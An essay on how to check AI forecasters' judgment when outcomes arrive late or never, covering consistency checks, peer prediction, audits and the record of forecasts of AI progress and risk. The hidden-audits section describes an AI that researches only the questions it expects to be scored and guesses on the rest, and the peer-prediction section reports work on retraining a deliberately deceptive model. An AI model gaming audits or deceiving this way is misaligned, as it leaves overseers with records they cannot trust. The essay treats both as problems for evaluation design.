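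AI may have good judgment when results can correct it and poor judgment otherwise, but the two benchmarks don't establish this because their tasks also differ in other ways. In *TasteVal*, whose problems were chosen for their quick feedback, a model can try something, see the result and change course, whereas in *TASTE* it makes one choice between two written plans. Opus 5.5 also came out after the *TASTE* results, so its success in *TasteVal* doesn't show that one model can be excellent at the *TasteVal* task and poor at the *TASTE* one.

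### Which skills carry over

A good record on short-term questions is probably some evidence of skill on long-term ones, because both require a forecaster to find relevant facts, look up how often similar events have happened, and avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. An AI that can't do this for next month's central bank decision is unlikely to do it for a treaty in 2036. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving a good record no weight means being certain that the past no longer helps predict the future, and such certainty is itself poor forecasting.

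The Freeciv results modestly support the idea that a good record carries over. Lee and colleagues compared how 30 models ranked in the game and on ForecastBench's dataset questions, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.63 for game questions 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns, 0.48 at 210 turns and 0.43 overall. So models that forecast the real world well also tended to forecast the game well, especially its near future. But a general index of AI ability predicted the game rankings about as well, at 0.48. The link may therefore reflect general ability, in which case a forecasting record would be little more informative than any other difficult test.

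The case against transfer is that training on quick feedback can reward habits that fail elsewhere, such as expecting that nothing will change. Bosse and colleagues found that the plans of large institutions almost never happen within three months, so an AI trained on three-month questions should learn to give them low probabilities. But an event with a 2% chance each month has a 6% chance of happening within three months and a 91% chance within ten years. People make a similar mistake. A steady risk of 10% over five years adds up to 41% over 25 years, but most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it by too little for longer periods.

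The correction that developers use to push forecasts away from 50% can cause the same trouble. If it turns 80% into 89% when the right probability for a long-range question is 65%, the error grows from 15 points to 24. The models were overconfident about distant turns in Freeciv, which suggests this is a realistic danger.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that so many intermediate events can change the outcome that long-range forecasts resemble opinion polls more than predictions. Tetlock's nuclear results suggest that this is too sweeping, at least for subjects that change slowly. But Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so an excellent record on other subjects doesn't guarantee accuracy even where outcomes are known quickly.

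Both arguments could be right about different parts of a forecast. Searching for evidence and looking up past frequencies should help with almost any question. But a learned sense of how often things change, or a correction fitted to last quarter's results, may work only on questions like the ones it was learned from. A developer who wants people to trust an AI on harder questions could therefore report how well it performs without the corrections fitted to short-term results, and whether its lead over a constant forecast shrinks as the time span grows from a month to a year.

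## How can a judgment be checked when no outcome will arrive in time?

Without an outcome, we can sometimes show a forecast is wrong, but not that it is right. An outcome may be missing because it is decades away, or because nobody can observe what a rejected policy would have done. In other cases, the outcome would make the forecaster's reward worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who estimates the risk that a company will go bankrupt next quarter. If the company can pay her only when it survives, she does best to report a risk of zero.

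Researchers have proposed several ways to check judgments when most outcomes won't arrive in time. Some compare a forecaster's answers with one another, some compare different forecasters, and some use the few outcomes that do arrive.

### Consistency checks

The easiest method is to ask a forecaster related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.40 that a country will hold an early election, 0.25 that it will hold one and the opposition will win, and 0.25 that it will hold one and the opposition won't win. An early election can end only in one of those two ways, so the last two probabilities should add up to 0.40, but they add up to 0.50.

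If the AI had to trade at these prices, a trader could take its money without knowing anything about the election. The trader buys a contract on A for 40 cents and sells one contract on each of the other two for a total of 50 cents, which leaves 10 cents. The trader keeps the 10 cents whether or not there is an early election. If there isn't one, none of the contracts pays. If there is, the dollar collected on A covers the dollar owed on whichever of the other two came true.

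*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. It builds on Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who found that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers even to a question and its opposite. The newer paper has ten checks, including that two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and that the chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both. A ten-point gap counts for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If an AI gives an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, the guaranteed profit is 0.01 on the paper's scale, but with 0.89 and 0.01 it is almost 0.06.

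Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using forecasters built on eight language models and questions that resolved in mid-2024. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the less consistent forecasters were always less accurate, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions written from news articles |
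|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, of B given A, and of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A question and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But a test unrelated to forecasting also predicted accuracy fairly well (last row), so some of the relationship probably exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. There were few forecasters, so the differences between these correlations are uncertain.

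These checks give results before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. Failures were common in their study. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on more than half of the pairs that matched a question with its opposite.

But making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's related forecasts until they no longer contradict one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program targeted, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in Brier score.

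In the election example, the smallest adjustment that makes the three forecasts consistent changes them to about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.22. This improves their average Brier score whatever happens, but only by about 0.001. If the true probability of an early election is 0.80, nearly all of the error remains.

A forecaster can also pass without knowing anything, since answering 50% every time satisfies seven of the ten checks. False but consistent assumptions are harder to spot. If an AI's forecasts rest on the false assumption that the country's constitution forbids early elections, it will give all three events a probability near zero, and the numbers will add up. The checks can therefore prove that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one, but they can't prove that any forecast is right.

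### Reciprocal scoring

We can compare a forecaster's answers with other people's instead of with one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate. They pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to research the question seriously, the best guess about the other group's answer is also the best guess about the truth.

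If forecasters expect each other to be lazy, though, a lazy answer scores just as well. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each person does best by giving the same answer as the other two, whichever it is. One person who is known to work hard is enough to rule out the lazy answers, but only if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

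Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they alone know. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language might ignore it, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But whoever finds it must then persuade enough teammates to move the median.

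In a randomized experiment, rewarding people for forecasts close to superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring) improved their forecasts almost as much as rewarding closeness to actual outcomes on one measure, and about two thirds as much on another. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the price of oil. A third group, used for comparison, knew that a random draw would decide its prizes. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with outcome-based prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes. On the second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the figures were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32 in the same order.

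This was an easier test than the method would normally face. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they could expect to be more accurate than themselves. Two equally skilled groups might have less reason to treat each other's forecasts as a substitute for the truth.

A second study did use two evenly matched groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe most of those effects, but the teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

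The teams also forecast the total number of deaths, which is observable. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The two teams agreed closely on the policies even though they badly underestimated the deaths. Their policy estimates may have been better than their totals, but we can't tell from the agreement between the teams.

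### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Paying people to match one another penalizes anyone with an unusual opinion. Peer prediction tries to correct this by paying for answers that help predict other people's answers.

Suppose a journal editor asks two reviewers, Anna and Bob, about a paper. Reviewers like 20% of papers. When one likes a paper, the other does too 40% of the time, and when one dislikes it, the other likes it 15% of the time. Anna likes this paper. If the editor paid for agreement, she should say that she dislikes it, because there is a 60% chance that Bob does. Under one form of peer prediction, her payment for a report is instead:

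ln(chance of Bob's answer given Anna's report ÷ chance of Bob's answer without it)

| Anna's report | Payment if Bob likes it | Payment if Bob dislikes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes it (true) | +0.69 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| She dislikes it (false) | −0.29 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

Anna now does better by being honest, even though Bob will probably disagree with her. But this depends on everyone accepting the editor's percentages and on Bob being honest. If Anna and Bob both reject every paper, they each earn 0.06 per paper, about twice what they would average if both were honest.

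Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. A group that received a flat fee was more truthful. But the game was unusually easy to manipulate, and honest answers took no effort, which favored the flat fee.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if the editor doesn't know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The organizer pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The reasoning is that someone who likes a paper takes their own opinion as a sign that others will like it too, so people who dislike it tend to underestimate its support. The method needs many respondents and assumes they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.

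Most tests of the truth serum have told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the payments worked. Lehmann notes that these tests therefore measure the effect of the claim, not of the method. In one exception, participants saw only their running scores and gradually stopped claiming to recognize made-up names. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann calls the evidence "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them.

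Language models may be better suited to these methods than people are, because a developer can train a model on the payments without explaining them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used a small model to predict one larger model's answer with and without seeing another's. Retraining on the resulting scores mostly restored the truthfulness of a model that had been deliberately trained to deceive, although the small model was about one-sixtieth its size. A model that instead judged the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

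This is promising evidence that peer prediction can discourage lying. But the retrained model could give better answers before its deceptive training, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when models are honestly mistaken. Qiu and colleagues prove that reporting beliefs honestly is the best strategy if the models start from the same beliefs, and nearly the best if there is a large pool of models with varied beliefs. The proof doesn't address whether those beliefs are true.

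### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays out according to what happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays out according to the last trader's forecast. Traders take turns stating a probability, each having seen all the earlier ones, and the market has a small chance of ending after each forecast. When it ends, the organizer pays traders according to how much closer they moved the probability to its final value. The last forecast stands in for the truth because the last trader has seen the most information.

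The last few traders get a flat fee instead of a score, to discourage earlier traders from lying to sway the final forecast. Suppose the market is at 50% and a trader's information suggests 49%. If she says 99%, and the next trader believes her, knows little else and turns out to be the last, she gets an almost perfect score. If ten well-informed people trade after her, their information should outweigh the lie. To get ten flat-fee traders and an average of 40 scored traders, an organizer would give the market a 2% chance of ending after each forecast.

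Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have information that is independent given the true answer. The last assumption fails if everyone has read the same misleading report. The researchers did not run an experiment, but they call for one.

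*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises two practical difficulties. The first is that the last trader has great power. An organizer can set aside the last ten trades, but can't set aside the last ten people if traders are anonymous. The second is that two groups of traders may start from different beliefs, so the final value could depend on which group the last trader belonged to.

In one real market, psychologists traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The repeats took so long that the organizers settled the contracts at their final prices. According to Lehmann, those prices turned out to be correct for 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their winnings, so this is weak evidence of how people behave when they know that none will.

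### When everyone is wrong together

Reciprocal scoring, peer prediction and self-resolving markets can all reward a mistake that everyone shares, because the payments depend only on what the forecasters say. Suppose every engineer on two panels relies on the same faulty survey and puts the chance that a dam will fail at 2%, when it is really 20%. They would match one another's forecasts, predict one another's answers and settle a market at 2%, earning as much as if they were right.

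The same problem arises when people treat agreement between AI systems as a check. FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance of halving colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and Alexander was encouraged that these forecasts were close to each other and to a human superforecaster's. But according to FutureSearch's system, the US doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to tell in 2040 which forecast was right.

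How much the second AI adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this for six models without web access. On events after the models' training, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62 across pairs. It was 0.75 between pairs of Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Alibaba models.

If the errors of two forecasting systems had a correlation of 0.62, their agreement would be worth about as much as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more such systems could never raise that above 1.6. The correlation for FutureSearch and Preseen could be higher or lower. Their systems search the web, which may lead them to the same articles. But 0.62 overstates how many mistakes the models share, because two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have identical squared errors, and so a correlation of 1, without making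 any mistakes.

Alexander himself didn't always accept the answers the AIs agreed on. When he asked about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He set those answers aside because the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had a proven record. His objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the question about colds in 2040.

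Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If one AI had said 7% and the other 40%, at least one of them would have been wrong by 16.5 percentage points or more.

### Early indicators

A conditional tree connects a long-range forecast to events that will be settled sooner. The forecaster lists possible near-term events, estimates how likely each one is and says how the long-range forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. The best indicators are those expected to change the forecast most. Here are two invented ones for an AI that gives colds an 8% chance of halving by 2040:

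| Event by 2030 | Chance | 2040 forecast if it happens | 2040 forecast if it doesn't | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nasal spray prevents most colds in a large trial | 10% | 35% | 5% | 0.0081 |
| The project doubles its budget | 50% | 9% | 7% | 0.0001 |

The last column shows how much knowing each result would improve the Brier score of the 2040 forecast, on average, if the AI's estimates are right. The trial is 81 times as useful as the budget, even though its result is easier to guess. The tree can then branch again. If the spray works, the next question might be whether a third of households use it by 2035.

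By 2030 we could score the 10% against an outcome, and over many such indicators we could tell whether the AI's near-term forecasts were any good. We could also check whether it updated its forecast as its tree specified. If it had forecast 35% in the event of a successful trial but stayed at 8% after one, it would have to explain why. However, the 35% itself can't be scored until 2040. A spray might work in a trial and then fail because few people use it every day for a mild illness.

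Choosing the indicators is also a matter of judgment. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests using reciprocal scoring, which would reward people for predicting which questions other forecasters will find most informative. That would encourage careful thought, but it wouldn't penalize anyone if they all overlooked the same important indicator.

A related method, choice-matching, uses near-term outcomes to reward honest long-range forecasts. Lehmann's example pairs a question about fusion power in 2100 with one about a fusion milestone in 2030. Part of each person's reward depends on how well the people who gave the same answer about 2100 predict the 2030 milestone. A fusion skeptic would want to be grouped with other skeptics, so she has a reason to answer the 2100 question honestly.

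This works only if beliefs about the two questions go together. Researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to plant trees. Only 54% of the people they surveyed thought that willingness to pay for one went with willingness to pay for the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

### Hidden audits

Lehmann points out that checking only a few answers is enough to keep forecasters honest, as long as any answer might be among those checked. He imagines people forecasting whether ten scientific findings would hold up in repeat experiments, when there is money to repeat only one.

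If there is a 5% chance that the organizer will score an answer, the expected penalty is 5% of the usual one. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which answer has the lowest, so forecasters still do best to report what they believe. But they lose less by being careless. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% would normally add 0.04 to their expected Brier score; here they would add only 0.002. The organizer can make up for this by raising the reward twentyfold.

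The same idea could apply to AI forecasts if an examiner mixed questions that will resolve soon with questions that won't. But the method fails if the forecaster can tell them apart, which is usually easy because the deadline, such as "by March 2027" or "by 2060", shows whether a question will be scored. A forecaster could carefully research the questions that will be scored, guess at the rest, and still earn an excellent record in the audit. An AI could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its training rewarded effort only on questions with answers. Questions about a simulated game such as Freeciv would be even easier to recognize.

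An examiner could make the checkable questions harder to spot by using ones whose answers exist but aren't public yet, such as the results of a finished but unpublished clinical trial. Even then, a forecaster who couldn't tell which questions were checkable might answer those more accurately than the rest, perhaps because more has been written about them.

An examiner can estimate the accuracy of a large set of judgments by checking a random sample of them. Suppose an AI forecasts whether each of 1,000 published findings would hold up, and the examiner picks 50 at random and has those experiments repeated. The AI's score on the 50 is a fair estimate of its score on the other 950, even if nobody ever checks them. This method doesn't work for forecasts about 2060, because none of the outcomes can be observed yet.

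### What each method can refute

The table ranks the methods by how much a bad result would prove.

| Method | What a bad result shows | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden audit of a random sample | The forecaster is inaccurate on this set of questions | Errors on questions outside the set |
| Early indicators | The near-term forecasts are inaccurate | A wrong link between the indicator and the final outcome |
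| Consistency checks | At least one of this forecaster's answers is wrong | A coherent but false view of the world |
| Comparing AI systems | At least one system is wrong, but not which | Mistakes that the systems share |
| Reciprocal scoring, peer prediction, self-resolving markets | Someone's answers don't match or help to predict the others' | Mistakes that the group shares, and coordinated lies |

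The methods in the last row are mainly ways to motivate people or train models, and a forecaster who scores badly on them may be the only one who is right. Someone testing an AI's forecasts for 2040 could start with consistency checks, which take little effort and give an answer the same day. They could then ask the AI for a few hundred indicators that will resolve within two or three years, record how it says each result would change its long-range forecasts, and check whether its forecasts change that way as the results come in.

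## What does this imply for forecasts of AI progress and AI risk?

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this is weak evidence about whether they also underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Many forecasts of AI progress resolve within a year or two, so people who disagree can find out who was closer, whereas forecasts of human extinction may never resolve in a way that anyone can use. A near-term result can still inform an estimate of the risk, but only if it bears on why people disagree about that risk.

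### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The comparison is less rigorous for company leaders, because they choose what to predict and seldom attach probabilities.

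Many of the other forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast in August 2025 that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

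More recent forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that AI could complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and all three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

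One group did much better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research organization Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
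|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

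These readers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while most of the Institute's panel, answering more than six months later, expected slower progress over a longer period. So it was possible to foresee the pace of progress on benchmarks. The readers did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and they overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high, which it did.

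### How much the misses prove

The most striking forecasting error was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd reports that in September AI solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

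Alexander reports that some experts don't think these misses reveal a problem with forecasting. A reasonable argument for their view is that a good forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, so a single surprise proves little. A long list of surprises also proves less than it seems to if they have the same cause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten unexpectedly high results. The chance that all ten happen is about one in ten million if the results are independent, but 20% if they all depend on whether AI has an unusually fast year.

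The forecasts about mathematics are linked in this way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 6% a year. A forecast of 5% for what remained of 2026 was therefore no more pessimistic than the experts' long-range forecast, and counting both as errors would mostly count the same belief twice.

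Todd traces several of his own misses to a single mistake as well. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that the same amount of progress that raises a benchmark score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

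But a shared cause can explain only some of these misses. If an unusually fast year has a 20% chance, three in a row have less than a 1% chance, unless forecasters misjudged how fast a usual year is. People made the forecasts described here in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, so they had time to learn from earlier misses. I think forecasters do tend to underestimate AI progress on technical measures. They don't underestimate everything about AI, since most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

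### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A 2022 tournament lets us compare people's short-term accuracy with their views on catastrophe. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They forecast near-term events and long-range risks, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Here a catastrophe means that at least 10% of the people alive die within five years. The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the last row comes from a later summary by the institute.

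| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The discussion changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The format may also have contributed. In an online discussion of the results, participants described hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. A reader there pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

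By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't do better than simply predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

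The experts' forecasts about AI were clearly closer to what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
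| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four. In that case the ratio would be closer to that of one result, perhaps 3 to 1.

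The experts may also have done better on AI because they generally expect rapid change, which would make their forecasts more accurate in any field that advances quickly. On climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, whereas superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

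The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of each long-range risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. Asking the more accurate participants therefore can't settle whether to believe 1% or 6%.

This evidence would be stronger if the participants had differed more in skill. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, and when people have similar scores, luck can easily hide a relationship. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. A person's accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative about their forecasts of AI risk, but four linked results are too few to measure it.

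### When a near-term event should change a risk estimate

Suppose one school of forecasters puts the risk of extinction at 1%, another puts it at 6%, and we find them equally credible, so our combined estimate is 3.5%. The schools also forecast a near-term event, such as AI passing a difficult test by next year. The first school gives it a 5% chance, the second gives it 20%, and it happens.

The second school gave the event four times the probability, so our credence in the two schools shifts from 50:50 to 20:80. The combined estimate becomes:

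0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 6% = 5%

If the event hadn't happened, the estimate would have fallen only slightly, to about 3.3%, because both schools thought it unlikely.

This calculation treats each school's views as a package, so that evidence for one part is evidence for the rest. But the schools might disagree about the test because they disagree about how fast AI is improving, and disagree about extinction because they differ on whether people could control a very capable AI. If those two disagreements have nothing to do with each other, we should consider all four combinations:

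| Pace of progress | Difficulty of control | Credence before | Chance of the event | Credence after | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Easy | 25% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Slow | Hard | 25% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Fast | Easy | 25% | 20% | 40% | 1% |
| Fast | Hard | 25% | 20% | 40% | 6% |

The event raises our credence in fast progress from 50% to 80%. But our credence that control is hard is still 50%, so our risk estimate stays at 3.5%. The second school has shown only that it knows more about tests of AI.

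The tournament's results are closer to this second case. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. A reader in the online discussion quotes the study as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 near-term indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI risk. When two schools expect nearly the same near future, hardly any near-term result can show which is right. If the two schools had given the event 18% and 20%, the combined estimate would have risen from 3.5% to only 3.6%.

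Similarly, people in AI Digest's survey who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The pace of progress can also matter within a single school. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

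| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If someone who accepts these figures and considers only these two scenarios raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their estimate for 2100 would rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. A test result that surprised everyone could therefore raise both schools' estimates without giving any reason to prefer either school. But the 2% and the 10% are untested judgments, and at most one of the two scenarios will happen.

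### Why extinction forecasts resist scoring

If humanity survives until 2100, that will barely help anyone choose between forecasts of a 1% and a 6% risk of extinction by then. The forecasts gave survival a 99% and a 94% chance, so someone who found them equally credible beforehand should then favor the 1% forecast by only about 51:49. Even if the true risk were 6%, there would be a 94% chance that humanity survived and the 1% forecast got the better Brier score. Even testing forecasts of 1% risks requires many outcomes, and forecasters can observe only one for humanity.

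It's also hard to infer people's beliefs about extinction from bets. A contract that pays out on extinction could never pay anyone, so a pessimist could instead borrow money from an optimist and repay it with interest if the world still exists. But small changes in ordinary interest rates would hide differences in belief. At 4% interest, a loan of $100 grows to about $267 over 25 years. A lender who saw a 1% chance of extinction in that time would want $269 back, and one who saw a 6% chance would want $284. Changing the interest rate by about 0.2 percentage points would have the same effect as that disagreement.

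The forecast may also change the outcome. Suppose a 6% forecast is correct and alarms governments enough to pass strict safety rules, which cut the risk to 1%. If the world then survives, the forecast will look too pessimistic, even though it may have helped prevent the catastrophe. Some forecasters on the Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Forecasters can at least make that assumption visible by giving one risk if governments act and another if they don't.

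People may not have a stable number in mind. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this, since experts had already considered their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much smaller the effect is for them. Even an effect a hundredth as large would exceed the sixfold gap between 1% and 6%.

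Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% to 18% by then. It will be clear whether such an event has happened, but it may not be clear what that implies about extinction. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and a power grid failure would be little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

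### Whose record should count

People who follow AI closely have the better record on benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) checks the predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and finds that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. The scenario overestimated the pace, but most other forecasters underestimated it by more. The same team made and graded the predictions, so an independent check would be more convincing.

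Superforecasters have changed their minds since 2022, so their low forecasts from that year are a poor guide to what they believe now. On the Institute's panel in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence by 2047 if it arrives this century, slightly earlier than the median expert's 2050. (The definition requires an AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.) Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

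A good record of forecasting AI's technical progress may not carry over to politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. The essay correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, write notes to themselves to solve problems and then work as agents. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture, predicting, for instance, a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. It predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but they still compete.

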